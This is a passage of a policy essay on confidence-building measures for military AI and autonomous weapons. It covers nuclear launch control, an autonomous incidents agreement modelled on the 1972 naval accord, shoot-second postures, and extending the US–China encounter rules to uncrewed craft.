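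The trade therefore looks best in peacetime, for warning systems, locks, recall functions and information about procedures, and worst for targeting and navigation. Joint civilian research could be a good or a bad trade, because a method for making AI more robust may work as well in a missile as in a car. Horowitz and Scharre want governments to define the subject of such research carefully for this reason.

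Toner proposed that the United States say openly that nobody yet knew how to test machine-learning systems well enough for battle, a step that avoids most of the dilemma. Horowitz replied that the Pentagon understood this better than people assumed, and cited its caution about fielding such systems. Scharre was less sure, and thought senior leaders were mainly telling people to go faster and work out the testing later. Toner's low opinion of the systems dates from early 2021 and no longer fits the best AI models, but a government could still make such a statement about particular uses where testing lags behind. A rival might suspect a trick to slow it down, especially if the country making the statement kept fielding new systems.

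### Human control of nuclear launches

One of the two nuclear proposals is an agreement among nuclear powers that only people may decide to launch nuclear weapons. It would rule out any automatic trigger, including a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically after an attack has killed a country's leaders. A software fault could then not launch the weapons without a human decision.

The March 2021 panel strongly supported this idea. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up, had just recommended that the United States publicly affirm its policy of human control over nuclear weapons and ask Russia and China to do the same. Toner called the recommendation a "no brainer", though perhaps one to revisit in a few decades. Kerstin Vignard of UNIDIR liked it because the United States could act alone and then press others to follow. Scharre saw it as a minimum test, since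 governments that could not agree even on a non-binding statement about nuclear launches were unlikely to agree on anything harder. Presidents Biden and Xi met that minimum in November 2024, when they agreed on human control over nuclear weapons.

The best argument against the measure comes from deterrence theory. A nuclear state deters attack by being able to retaliate. Its leaders may fear a decapitation strike, which would kill them or cut their communications before they could order retaliation. They then have a reason to launch at the first sign of an attack, even an ambiguous one. If retaliation were automatic, they could wait without losing the ability to retaliate. Horowitz and Scharre accept that a ban on automation might make such a state more tempted to strike first or respond to a false alarm.

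But automation only shifts the danger of a false alarm from the leaders to a machine, which must tell a real attack from an imaginary one with nobody able to overrule it. A state that fears decapitation can protect its ability to retaliate in other ways, such as with mobile missiles and hidden submarines. These may be expensive or vulnerable, so the argument for automation is strongest for a poor state with a small arsenal.

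The usual historical example is the Soviet system known as Perimeter. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In Horowitz and Scharre's account, it would have bypassed senior commanders but left the final decision to a fairly junior officer. A promise that humans will control every launch might therefore have allowed it. Negotiators would have to decide whether any human could make the final decision, or only someone who normally has the authority to order a launch.

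The pledge also doesn't cover the information that reaches the person deciding. People tend to trust machines too much, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system, some with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse, missing events it failed to flag and following its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. An officer with a persuasive warning system might make the same mistake, so Horowitz suggests that states might also agree on human involvement in early warning. Such an agreement would probably address a more likely failure than a computer firing missiles on its own.

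Another weakness is that the states most willing to sign the pledge may need it least. Horowitz expects countries that are confident they can retaliate to take fewer risks with AI, and thinks North Korea or even Pakistan might be more tempted by automation. Horowitz and Scharre note that cheating would do little harm, since most states would sign only if the pledge already matched their practice. Signing would therefore change little at first, and the main benefit would come later, if the pledge made it harder for a government to start automating launches.

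Nobody has a good way to verify such a promise. Horowitz told the panel that it could still be valuable, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system either but helped to create a strong norm. He conceded that the lack of verification may have made violations more likely. Toner hoped for technical methods that let a computer check another system without showing people its contents, much as a sniffer dog checks a suitcase without opening it. Vignard supported such research but didn't want governments to wait years for it before making any agreement.

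### Crews on nuclear submarines and bombers

The other nuclear proposal would ban nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft that can return to base, such as submarines, bombers and fighters. It would not cover missiles, bombs or torpedoes, which make a one-way trip. Horowitz and Scharre knew of no state that had deployed a nuclear-armed craft of the kind the ban would cover. They see the crew as an extra safeguard, since people on board can still physically stop a launch if the software fails or someone hacks the communications link. Some American commanders already agreed. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who led the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, wanted people aboard the new B-21 bomber, particularly for its nuclear mission.

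The one real attraction of uncrewed craft for carrying nuclear weapons is endurance. An uncrewed submarine might stay hidden for years, and an uncrewed bomber refuelled in the air might fly for weeks. For a country with few nuclear weapons, this could make retaliation more certain and so reduce the pressure to strike first. Horowitz still expects most states to avoid such craft because they want firm control over their nuclear weapons.

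Horowitz makes an exception for Russia. Russian officials have discussed an uncrewed nuclear bomber, and in 2018 President Putin described a nuclear-armed underwater drone now known as Poseidon. Its design and status are uncertain. In theory it could wait near an enemy coast for years, but Horowitz considers it more a torpedo than a platform, in which case the ban would not apply to it. Horowitz and Scharre argue that it is easier to prohibit weapons that nobody has deployed, but the ban may also be easier because it leaves out the Russian project closest to the danger it addresses. A rule limiting how long a nuclear weapon may wait unattended would cover such a weapon, though Russia would be much less likely to accept that rule than the ban.

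### How others extended the list

Apart from the nuclear pledge, Toner most favored military-to-military talks and testing standards. Vignard wanted governments to make more use of existing rules. Article 36 of an additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. The word "methods" could cover AI that isn't itself a weapon, such as software that advises commanders. These reviews have two weaknesses. States keep them secret, and a system that keeps learning may change after lawyers have approved it.

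In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on confidence-building measures for foundation models, which are large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks. Shoker and colleagues published its proceedings that August. Companies build most of these models, so many of the proposed measures are things that AI developers could do without waiting for a treaty:

- Developers could publish "system cards" that describe a model's intended uses, its limits and what testers found when they tried to make it misbehave. In defence, a card might help outsiders interpret strange behaviour after an accident. But outsiders often cannot check a card, and a rival may have reasons to overstate or understate what its model can do.
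- Developers could mark AI-generated images and text so that others can trace their origin. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling soldiers to surrender. Marks might help to expose such fakes, but ordinary image compression removes some of them, and states that value deniability won't want to use them.
- Developers and governments could share reports of accidents and near misses, as airlines do. The participants could not settle what would count as an incident or why a developer would report one honestly.

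The workshop also proposed crisis hotlines, joint exercises, and shared data for safety tests. A smaller proposal, which bears directly on the testing dilemma, was for a government to state which worrying capabilities need approval and which officials must give it. This would reveal even less than publishing test procedures but still give rivals some evidence that the government isn't rushing.

UNIDIR's *AI and International Security*, written by Puscas and published in October 2023, divides the risks of AI into those of the technology itself, such as brittleness, hacking and misplaced trust, and those to global security, namely miscalculation, escalation and the spread of weapons. Puscas deliberately proposed no measures in that study. Many of the measures in the July 2024 follow-up match those in the CNAS report, including military talks, civilian safety research and the sharing of good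 testing practice. The follow-up adds training for states that lack the expertise to review AI weapons, and a UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI.

The overlap between these lists is weaker support than it looks, because many of the same people worked on them. Toner reviewed the CNAS report before publication and gave an interview for the 2023 UNIDIR study. Sarah Shoker reviewed that study, as did Lauren Kahn, a co-author of the *Orbis* article. Two CNAS researchers helped write the workshop proceedings. Horowitz and Scharre had advised the National Security Commission on AI, which adopted some of their ideas.

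Government delegates provided a more independent check in May 2024, when UNIDIR discussed its list with representatives from every UN regional group. According to Puscas, they found the flexibility of such measures useful and thought that talks could start before any regulation. Several wanted to include countries that don't develop AI and to close the gap in expertise. The CNAS report focuses on major military powers and hardly mentions this concern. Some delegates also thought that the discussion focused too much on risks and too little on benefits, such as better protection of civilians.

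Governments disagree more sharply about how these measures relate to a treaty. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, the Non-Aligned Movement and others have insisted that confidence-building measures must not replace binding rules, while other states treat the measures as a goal in their own right. Britain has argued that a treaty could not replace confidence-building measures, and that states would need them even if they agreed on a treaty. Horowitz and Scharre likewise write that the measures do not rule out arms control. But a government that wants a ban has reason to be suspicious if the states most opposed to a ban are also the keenest on voluntary measures.

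## The proposed international autonomous incidents agreement

In their 2021 CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", a set of rules for encounters between autonomous craft. The agreement is modelled partly on the 1972 naval agreement and would apply mainly at sea and in the air. Predictable behaviour should make an accident less likely to escalate and help a government judge whether anyone intended what a rival's machine did.

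### What the agreement would contain

Horowitz and Scharre described the parts of an agreement but left the rules of behaviour for others to draft. Besides following the rules, governments would tell each other about possible deployments of autonomous systems in disputed areas. Their militaries would consult to settle questions, perhaps with a hotline for dealing with an incident as it happened. The agreement could be less formal than the 1972 one and would not have to be legally binding, but it would probably have to be in writing so that each party knew what to expect.

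The proposal had been public for more than two years when CNAS held a workshop on it in Washington in 2023, but much was still unsettled. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, an account from one of the project's funders, lists the workshop's questions, which included whether an autonomous boat that obeys the ordinary collision regulations is behaving responsibly enough, which types of system matter most, and how rivals might share findings after an accident or a near miss. One participant thought people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before.

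Kahn (2023), in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, focused more on the aftermath of an accident. With older weapons, people make the decisions in real time, so militaries have no established procedure for an accident involving a machine that decided for itself. Kahn wanted the agreement to provide one, including a way to settle who is responsible and ways for the governments involved to de-escalate. She thought the time was right because AI was mature enough for military use, but its future military forms were still open to influence.

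States may find it hard to accept giving notice of deployments in the places where notice would help most. In the South China Sea, if the United States notified China before sending a drone boat, it could look like asking permission. China could object for the same reason to announcing patrols in waters it considers its own. Negotiators would probably need a clause stating that notice does not affect anyone's legal claims.

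### Prize law as a model

Horowitz and Scharre's other, much older historical model is prize law, which began in the 12th century and developed more fully among European states between the 15th and 19th. It governed how ships treated each other in wartime, including which ships a captain could attack, what cargo he could seize, how ships had to identify themselves and how to keep crews safe. A captain weeks from home could not ask for instructions, so governments set the rules beforehand and left him to apply them. A navy similarly sets rules in advance when it launches an autonomous craft that may lose contact.

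Prize law also applied to privateers, private ships that a government licensed to capture enemy merchant vessels. Privateers sought profit, so governments and courts could use financial incentives to control them. According to a Cato Institute history of privateering, a court threw out the first two American captures of the War of 1812 because the captains of the captured ships had not yet had a chance to learn of the war. The United States also required smaller privateers to post a bond, which they forfeited if they broke the rules. Some rules grew out of bargains between enemies. In *Was Privateering Plunder Efficient?*, Leeson and Nowrasteh describe ransom and parole contracts between privateers and the merchant ships they caught, which saved much of the wealth that plunder would have destroyed. They argue that such bargains work when the contracts are enforceable and cheap to make.

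The analogy therefore describes the problem better than it suggests a remedy. An autonomous boat may be as much on its own as an 18th-century frigate, but it has no prize money to lose, and no court will rule on what it did. The nearest equivalent might be for each government to promise to pay for any damage its autonomous craft cause, regardless of fault. Prize law also had a long tradition behind it, while autonomous craft have no comparable body of custom. Perl-Rosenthal (2024), in *An Interpolity Legal Regime in the eighteenth century*, argues that states shaped prize law along with mariners, merchants and jurists working between empires.

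### Why the rules should enforce themselves

Without a court, the rules will last only if each side is better off keeping them. Horowitz and Scharre give two examples from the law of war in which the enemy's natural reaction punishes violations, so nobody has to organise the punishment. One is the ban on perfidy, which includes pretending to surrender in order to attack. An army that does this will soon face an enemy that ignores white flags. The other is the ban on giving "no quarter", or refusing to take prisoners. An army that breaks this rule will face an enemy that fights to the death.

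Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, similarly argues that international law in general works only as far as the parties can enforce it on themselves. His earlier article *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) finds a mixed record of compliance, which it attributes to reciprocity. Democracies were more likely to comply with treaties they had ratified, but ratification made no difference to the behaviour of other states. Reciprocity was stronger, however, when both warring parties had ratified. These findings come from wartime and apply only loosely to peacetime encounters. They suggest that a binding agreement would not by itself change Chinese behaviour, though it might strengthen reciprocity.

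Compliance also depends on the kind of rule. The New Rambler's *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's book, reports that Morrow expects less compliance where control is decentralised or monitoring is costly. A navy can set the behaviour of a whole autonomous fleet from one office, which it could never do with its captains, but it can't control a fault it doesn't know about. Monitoring autonomous craft is fairly cheap on the surface and in the air but expensive under water.

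In Morrow's account, states that ratify a treaty expect each other to comply "up to the limits of their control". An agreement on autonomous craft would have to define those limits. Excusing software faults would let a government pass off any deliberate act as a fault, while counting them as breaches would make an accident a violation that the other side may feel it has to respond to.

### Visible behaviour and hidden code

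Compliance with limits on autonomous weapons is usually hard to check because outsiders can't see the software and militaries don't want to show it to them. Horowitz and Scharre address this by proposing rules about conduct. Another navy can see where a drone goes, how close it comes and whether it fires, even though it can't read the code.

Whether compliance can be verified depends on how negotiators write the rules. Radar can show whether autonomous boats are staying 500 metres from crewed warships, but not whether a person approved every shot, because the shot looks the same either way. The 2023 workshop treated remotely controlled and autonomous craft as a single category partly because, as Founders Pledge explains, nobody can verify the difference from a distance.

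In *Uncrewed but Confident*, Shugart (2024) likewise argues that agreements between distrustful rivals should cover only what they can verify, because other provisions invite suspicions of cheating, "real or imagined". He adds that China tends to see verification as an advantage for the stronger party and wants trust to be established first. Watching a drone from a passing ship requires no inspectors, so it largely avoids China's objection.

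Observation is much less useful for rules about rare events. A thousand quiet encounters are good evidence that a drone keeps its distance, but almost no evidence of what it will do the first time someone shoots at it. A software update could also change its behaviour overnight, making its record irrelevant.

An observer also cannot see intent, but clear rules help indirectly. If a government has promised to keep its boats 500 metres away and one comes within 100, the explanation is either a fault or a deliberate breach, and the other side can ask which it was. Without the rule, the approach might have been normal practice.

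### The "shoot-second" declaration

Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a government could begin without an agreement by announcing, "If you fire at our autonomous ship/aircraft/vehicle, it will fire back defensively." Other states would then have a reason not to shoot. If every state made the same declaration and adopted a "shoot-second posture", in which autonomous craft fire only if fired on first, the result could be stable. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to a driver who announces, "I will drive on the right side of the road," and suggests that others do the same to avoid a crash.

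The threat is at least believable. Horowitz and Scharre contrast it with a claim that a machine will start a war by itself and that no leader could stop it, which they think nobody would believe. Navies already let captains of crewed ships fire in self-defence. But a captain can judge whether a shot was an attack or a mistake, and the software may not be able to.

The declaration covers only firing, and a rival can interfere with a drone in many other ways. The Russian fighter that brought down an American drone over the Black Sea in 2023 dumped fuel on it and struck it but, in Shugart's account, did not fire a shot. A state could extend the declaration to ramming, jamming or dazzling a craft's cameras, but the software would then have to interpret another kind of ambiguous event for each addition.

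The craft must also survive the first shot to return fire. A large autonomous warship might, but a small drone boat probably wouldn't. To make the threat credible for small craft, their owner would have to let neighbouring craft retaliate for them, so a single shot could draw a whole group into the fight.

### When waiting stops paying

Holding fire is only sometimes a coordination problem like driving on the right, where a clear announcement may be enough because nobody gains by switching once everyone else keeps right.

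Let *c* be what a side loses by starting a fight that the other side would not have started. Let *f* be the extra damage a side suffers if it waits and the other side fires first. If *p* is the chance that the other side is about to fire, waiting is better when *pf* is less than (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently, when *p* is less than *c*/(*c* + *f*).

Suppose two drone boats meet on an ordinary day. A needless fight would do 90 units of harm, while being hit first would do only 10 because the boats are cheap (both values are invented). Each government should hold fire unless it is more than 90% sure that the other is about to shoot, so the comparison with driving works well.

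In a crisis between fleets of missile-armed craft, the loss from a needless fight might be only 20, because war already seems likely, and the loss from being hit first might be 80. A side that puts the chance of an attack above 20% now has reason to shoot first. Each side also knows that the other faces the same temptation, which raises its estimate of *p*. Shugart's account of the US–China rivalry gives reasons to fear this second case. He points to the advantage of striking first in missile warfare and to Chinese doctrine, which emphasises sudden attacks to gain control of the air and of information.

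If firing first is advantageous even against an opponent who would have waited, *c* is negative, and no reassurance can make the promise hold. Horowitz and Scharre cite the submarine as a historical warning. Under prize law, warships were expected to look after the crews of the merchant ships they captured. In 1912 Admiral John Fisher, a retired head of the Royal Navy, told the British cabinet that submarines could not do this. The blog post *cruiser rule* (2012) summarises his reasoning that a submarine had no spare sailors to take a captured ship to port and no room for prisoners, so "there is nothing a submarine can do except sink her capture." A submarine that surfaced to follow the rules also exposed itself to attack. The result in the First World War was unrestricted submarine warfare.

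Governments then tried the same rules again in the London Protocol of 1936. Robertson, writing on the law of naval warfare, explains that the protocol held submarines to the rules for surface warships when attacking merchant ships. Hoffman notes in *Legal Aspects of Submarine Warfare* that it bound 48 nations and that belligerents consistently violated it in the Second World War.

The submarine rules failed because they required submarines to give up the concealment that made them useful. A wartime rule that autonomous craft must stop fighting when they lose contact with their controllers would probably fail for the same reason, since militaries want autonomy largely so that craft can keep fighting without contact. A peacetime rule to keep clear of other ships limits their usefulness much less, so states have less reason to break it.

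### One false alarm in a thousand

The shoot-second posture also depends on a craft being able to tell whether it has been fired on. Suppose, for illustration, that a craft wrongly concludes it is under fire once in every 1,000 encounters, and that there are 500 encounters a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken shot is about 39% in a year (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) and about 92% over five years.

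The other craft then escalates the incident by following the rule, since it has come under fire and so fires back. Each government can look at its own craft's records and conclude in good faith that the other side shot first. If every state follows the posture, none has a motive to cheat in ordinary conditions, but a single false alarm can start an exchange of fire. Horowitz and Scharre's claim of mutual stability therefore holds much better for deliberate attacks than for mistakes.

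Better software would help, but the error rate would have to fall to about one in 50,000 encounters to bring the yearly chance of a mistaken shot down to 1%. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, testers would need roughly 150,000 realistic trials without an error. Simulations could supply that many if they were close enough to conditions at sea.

Real errors would not be independent, because many craft may run the same software. An unusual combination of light and waves might not occur for years, then cause a dozen boats to make the same mistake in one afternoon. For the same average error rate, the chance of any mistakes in a given year would therefore be lower than 39%, but a bad year would have many more of them.

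Automated defences have made fatal mistakes before. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), a short article by Scharre, describes how American Patriot air defence systems shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. People were involved in both decisions, but automation was part of the reason they didn't understand how the system worked.

The most useful change would be a rule that uncrewed craft may not return fire without a person's approval. A crewed ship fires back to save the people aboard, but an uncrewed boat can retreat and report, and its owner can accept losing it. If the person caught nine false alarms in ten, the 39% in the example would fall to about 5%. The Patriot cases give reason to doubt that people would catch so many, although an officer with no crew to protect can take longer to decide. The craft would also have to hold fire whenever it lost contact. A rival could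 then destroy a few boats at little risk, which a navy might tolerate in peacetime but not in war.

A weaker rule would let a craft shoot down an incoming missile but not attack whoever launched it. A false alarm would then usually only waste ammunition. The parties could also limit a craft to one response before it had to withdraw. This would give officers a chance to use the hotline before the exchange escalated, though it would not prevent the first mistaken shot.

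### Marking autonomous craft

Horowitz and Scharre also considered having craft show how autonomous they are with paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts. Militaries already use similar signals. For instance, a fighter pilot may tip a wing to show an opponent the missiles underneath, which is convincing because the pilot actually has them. A light meant to signal autonomy would not prove that a craft is autonomous, since its owner could fit it to any craft and switch it on or off.

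Marking craft as autonomous or remotely controlled is useful only if states have good reasons to be truthful, and they may have reasons to lie. A government planning to ram a patrol boat might mark its craft as autonomous so that it could blame the software. Another might mark an autonomous craft as remotely controlled to make it seem safer.

Even an honest marking could mislead, because "levels of autonomy" are vague, especially for craft that switch between modes, a point Horowitz and Scharre credit to Toner. People sometimes misunderstand automated systems they operate themselves, as in the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, so a foreign sailor looking through binoculars will probably do worse. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal people trust but misread could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

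The paper also mentions a simpler option, in which everyone understands that certain types of craft behave in certain ways, just as they understand that some aircraft can carry nuclear weapons and others can't. This would work only if states were willing to keep the types distinct.

Shugart later proposed a narrower signal, to announce that an uncrewed craft has "gone rogue" and is no longer under effective control. This is more useful to a nearby captain than a signal showing the craft's level of autonomy, because it gives a clear reason to stay away. It may also be harder to abuse, because a government that signals it has lost control of its craft weakens its own case for protest if the other side then disables it. The agreement could make this explicit by allowing other parties to stop any craft that shows the signal.

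### Off-limits areas

States could also agree to keep autonomous systems out of some areas. Horowitz and Scharre's examples include demilitarised zones, airline routes, areas claimed by more than one country, and other countries' exclusive economic zones, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from a coast where the coastal country controls fishing and other resources. Compliance is easy to observe if the ban covers all uncrewed craft, but harder to check if it covers only autonomous ones, because other states cannot see the code that makes a craft autonomous.

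Territorial claims are a bigger obstacle. The areas where an incident would be most dangerous are often disputed, and a state that keeps its drones out may seem to give up its claim or its freedom to sail there. For the United States, staying out of foreign economic zones would mean giving up military activity in waters where it insists on free navigation. Horowitz and Scharre think the idea has the best chance where the parties already agree that an area is in dispute and have arrangements for keeping their forces apart.

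Shugart doubts that the United States and China would agree on permanent areas where uncrewed craft could operate only unarmed. He suggests that either or both militaries could instead announce temporary ones during a crisis. Each side could stay and keep watching the other. But a weapon inside a closed hull is hard to see, and an area that one side announces alone could look like an attempt to control the water. Agreeing on the form of these announcements before a crisis would reduce the second risk.

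### Horowitz's 2026 version

Horowitz, who was a deputy assistant secretary of defense from 2022 to 2024, returned to the proposal in a 2026 article for the *Texas National Security Review*. He describes the agreement mainly as a forum for sharing information about deployments of military systems that use machine learning. It could build on existing US–China talks about maritime incidents.

He thinks the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly", and expects the proposed one to work best in peacetime. He accepts that some uncertainty would always remain, because a system's autonomy cannot be observed directly. The main benefit would come after a software failure. Convincing a rival that the failure was an accident is hard, but it may be easier for a government that has already been sharing information.

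Horowitz attributes the 1972 agreement's success to notification and information sharing. But a new agreement that kept only these would lose the rules on manoeuvres, which gave officers specific grounds for complaint.

It would also need a narrower scope. Horowitz says that AI will be part of nearly all systems in some way, and no military will give notice of nearly everything it deploys. Negotiators might, for example, limit notice to armed craft that can choose their own movements or targets.

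He also worries about disclosure, and expects the United States to be especially cautious because it is concerned that China could overtake it in AI. He thinks the easiest measures would be an equivalent of the locks on nuclear weapons, but says it is still unclear how this would work technically for AI.

### Zhou Bo and Chinese interest

In a *New York Times* article in February 2020, Zhou Bo, then a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, called for confidence-building measures between the United States and China, including on military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. Horowitz and Scharre took this as a sign of interest in at least some parts of the Chinese military, but noted that incidents between US and Chinese forces had continued despite earlier agreements.

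In *US and China should learn from the Cold War* (2021), written after he retired, Zhou argued that if nobody could prevent the use of AI in weapons, the United States and China could lead in building norms and reducing the risks, and the sooner the better. But he thought the task was harder for them than it had been for Washington and Moscow, which had clear spheres of influence and could each destroy the other. It is easy to overstate how clear those spheres were, since American and Soviet warships met all over the world.

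Zhou also described a long-running deadlock in US–China military talks. The Americans want to discuss how ships and aircraft can avoid dangerous encounters. The Chinese reply that encounters in Chinese waters should stop or, in Zhou's words, "You are safest when you stay away." An autonomous incidents agreement would face the same difficulty, because China could refuse to discuss how American drones should behave in places where it doesn't want them at all.

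He renewed his call for a mechanism on the US–Soviet model after a Chinese fighter flew within metres of an American surveillance plane over the South China Sea in December 2022. In *Would a Cold War-style agreement help prevent China-US tensions from escalating?*, Chan reports that a former US defence official who had managed relations with the Chinese military was sceptical because the level of tension made the historical comparison doubtful.

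At least one other Chinese officer also favours such mechanisms. In March 2026 the China Maritime Studies Institute (CMSI) at the US Naval War College presented a translated article from the Chinese navy's command college that calls for dialogue, red lines and mechanisms to prevent miscalculation at sea. The article is about maritime competition in general, so it is only indirect evidence of support for rules on autonomous craft. Zhou advised in 2021 that the first step should be to observe the agreements the two countries had already made.

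## Extending US–China sea and air rules to uncrewed craft

The oldest US–China agreement on military encounters is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998. Under it, officers from both countries meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air, but it contains no rules on how ships and aircraft should behave. The two governments accepted such rules only in 2014 and 2015, and wrote them for crewed craft. In a March 2024 report for CNAS, Shugart set out the changes needed for the rules to cover drones.

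### From the EP-3 collision to the 2015 air rules

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided near Hainan, an island off China's south coast. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan, and China held its crew for eleven days. Washington and Beijing each blamed the other's pilot and disagreed about whether American surveillance planes should be flying there. The 1998 agreement gave their officers a forum to discuss these disputes but set no common standard for judging either pilot's conduct.

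On 22 April 2014, naval officials from 21 countries, including the United States and China, met at the Western Pacific Naval Symposium and agreed on the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. The code gives captains a shared set of signals and manoeuvres for meeting a foreign warship. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, called it a major breakthrough because China had accepted common rules in a multilateral forum. But the code is voluntary and applies only to naval vessels in the Western Pacific. It does not cover coast guards, which often confront each other in the South China Sea.

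That August a Chinese fighter made several close passes of an American P-8 patrol aircraft, again near Hainan. According to The National Interest's *MOUs*, the incident made Washington keen to get results before a summit in November. On 10 November 2014 the two defence ministries signed a memorandum on rules of behaviour for air and maritime encounters, and another on notifying each other of major military activities. In September 2015 they added a supplement to the first memorandum with rules for encounters between aircraft. Pilots should keep a safe distance, communicate clearly and, the Macau Daily Times noted, avoid rude language and gestures.

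Like the 1972 US–Soviet agreement, the 2014 memorandum relies heavily on older rules. In its preamble, which the USC US-China Institute reproduces, both governments acknowledge that the international collision regulations already apply to all their vessels, including naval ships. The memorandum covers military vessels "at sea", which NDTV takes to include territorial waters, while the 1972 agreement applied only on and over the high seas. Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told NDTV that the memorandum sets out no consequence for breaking its terms. The 1972 agreement had no penalties either, so the lack of them alone can't explain why the newer rules have worked less well.

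### Close encounters since 2014

In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer *Decatur* in the South China Sea. In June 2023 a Chinese warship cut across the path of another American destroyer, the *Chung-Hoon*, in the Taiwan Strait. According to Shugart, both incidents breached the collision regulations, and the memorandum should have prevented them. In October 2023 the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the decade before that.

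Some of these encounters might have been worse without the rules, but the rise in intercepts came well after both memorandums, so the rules were not enough to restrain Chinese pilots. After Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023, American officials reported that risky intercepts had fallen sharply, although the rules had not changed. The most likely explanation is that Chinese leaders control this pressure and reduced it for political reasons.

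Shugart thinks Chinese officials deliberately make American operations near China seem risky so that the United States will conduct fewer of them. If he is right, rules that make encounters safer also weaken a tactic that Beijing values. Uncrewed craft could change this calculation in either direction, because harassing a drone endangers no American lives. It may therefore frighten Washington less, but Chinese commanders may also feel freer to do it.

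### Talks as a reward or as a safety device

Shugart argues that Chinese officials treat military communication links as a reward for American behaviour they consider less hostile. Washington sees the links as a tool that may be most useful when relations are at their worst. The Cold War provides some support for the American view. According to The Watch, a US military journal, Washington used the hotline in 1967 to explain fleet movements in the Mediterranean that Moscow could have taken as hostile.

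Much of the US–China record fits Shugart's account. China suspended military contacts over American arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and again in 2010. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled the maritime consultations and other military talks. Biden and Xi agreed at their 2023 summit to restore contact, and the consultations resumed in April 2024. By contrast, the US and Soviet navies held their annual review in 1980 despite the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

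The record since 2024 is more mixed. The officers have met about twice a year, including in Qingdao in November 2024 (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2024). They met again in April 2025, during an escalating tariff war between the two countries. Baird Maritime's *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese Navy says* describes that meeting as the first working-level military talks of President Trump's second term. The timing suggests that Beijing does not offer talks only as a reward. Disputes over Taiwan may still endanger the channel, even if disputes over trade do not. That would be a weakness, because a clash over Taiwan is one of the cases in which the two militaries would most need to talk.

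Washington has also withheld military contact to show displeasure. After the EP-3 collision, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld cut back exchanges with the Chinese military, and in 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to RIMPAC, a large naval exercise. Exercises and exchange visits are not crisis channels, so the two governments' practices do differ, but less than Shugart suggests.

The United States and China still describe their military maritime talks differently in official statements. After a session in Honolulu in May 2026, U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) called the forum a discussion between operators about reducing unsafe and unprofessional encounters. The next session took place in Shanghai on 18–20 November, the same week Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026)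 said the session aimed to carry out what the two presidents had agreed and promote healthy relations between the militaries. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported that a separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. These meetings all took place while relations were good, so they don't show that the channel would survive a downturn.

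The sessions now include the practice that seems to have helped most in the US–Soviet case. CGTN (2025) reported that officers at the November 2025 meeting in Hawaii reviewed typical encounters at sea and in the air and assessed how well each side had followed the memorandum. Neither government has published what changed as a result, so there is no equivalent yet for China of Lehman's claim that the Soviets stopped a practice once the Americans had complained about it.

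Given this history, the better rules for uncrewed craft are those that work even when the two governments are not meeting. Unlike a promise to consult, an agreed light signal or radio frequency will still be useful if two drones collide and Beijing suspends talks in protest.

### Gaps in the military rules

The most basic gap is in the definitions. Shugart finds that both the 2014 memorandum and the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea appear to exclude uncrewed warships. The usual legal definition of a warship comes from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. CIMSEC's *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships* breaks it into four conditions: the vessel must be a ship, bear its country's external marks, be under an officer's command and have a crew under military discipline. A navy can paint marks on a drone boat and have an officer command it from shore, but the crew condition is harder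 to meet. *From technology to law*, an article on sea drones, notes that lawyers dispute what "manned" means in the present rules. If a crew can serve from a control room on land, a remotely controlled boat might qualify, but an autonomous one would have a weaker case.

Other gaps exist because the rules protect people but do not cover machines. Under the memorandum, commanders should avoid shining lights at the other side's bridge or lasers at its personnel. It does not discourage them from blinding a drone's cameras, interfering with its systems or jamming the link to its controllers. A ship could therefore blind an uncrewed boat in a busy shipping lane without breaking the memorandum, even though the boat might then run into a passing tanker. Shugart points out that a military may provoke an uncrewed craft to see how it reacts. The reaction reveals something about the craft's programming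 if it is autonomous, or about the operator's training and orders if a person is steering it.

Under the memorandum, each side should also get explicit consent before boarding or salvaging the other's military vessels or aircraft. An uncrewed boat outside the definition is not covered, though it needs this protection more than a crewed ship does because it has no crew to object.

Uncrewed craft may also lack the equipment to communicate over the standard frequencies that captains are supposed to use. A captain who gets no answer can't tell whether the craft cannot hear, has a fault or is ignoring the call. The 2015 air rules are ambiguous about how uncrewed aircraft should avoid collisions and contain little on how two uncrewed aircraft should interact. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea mentions uncrewed aircraft, though Shugart thinks it would need updating for fully autonomous ones.

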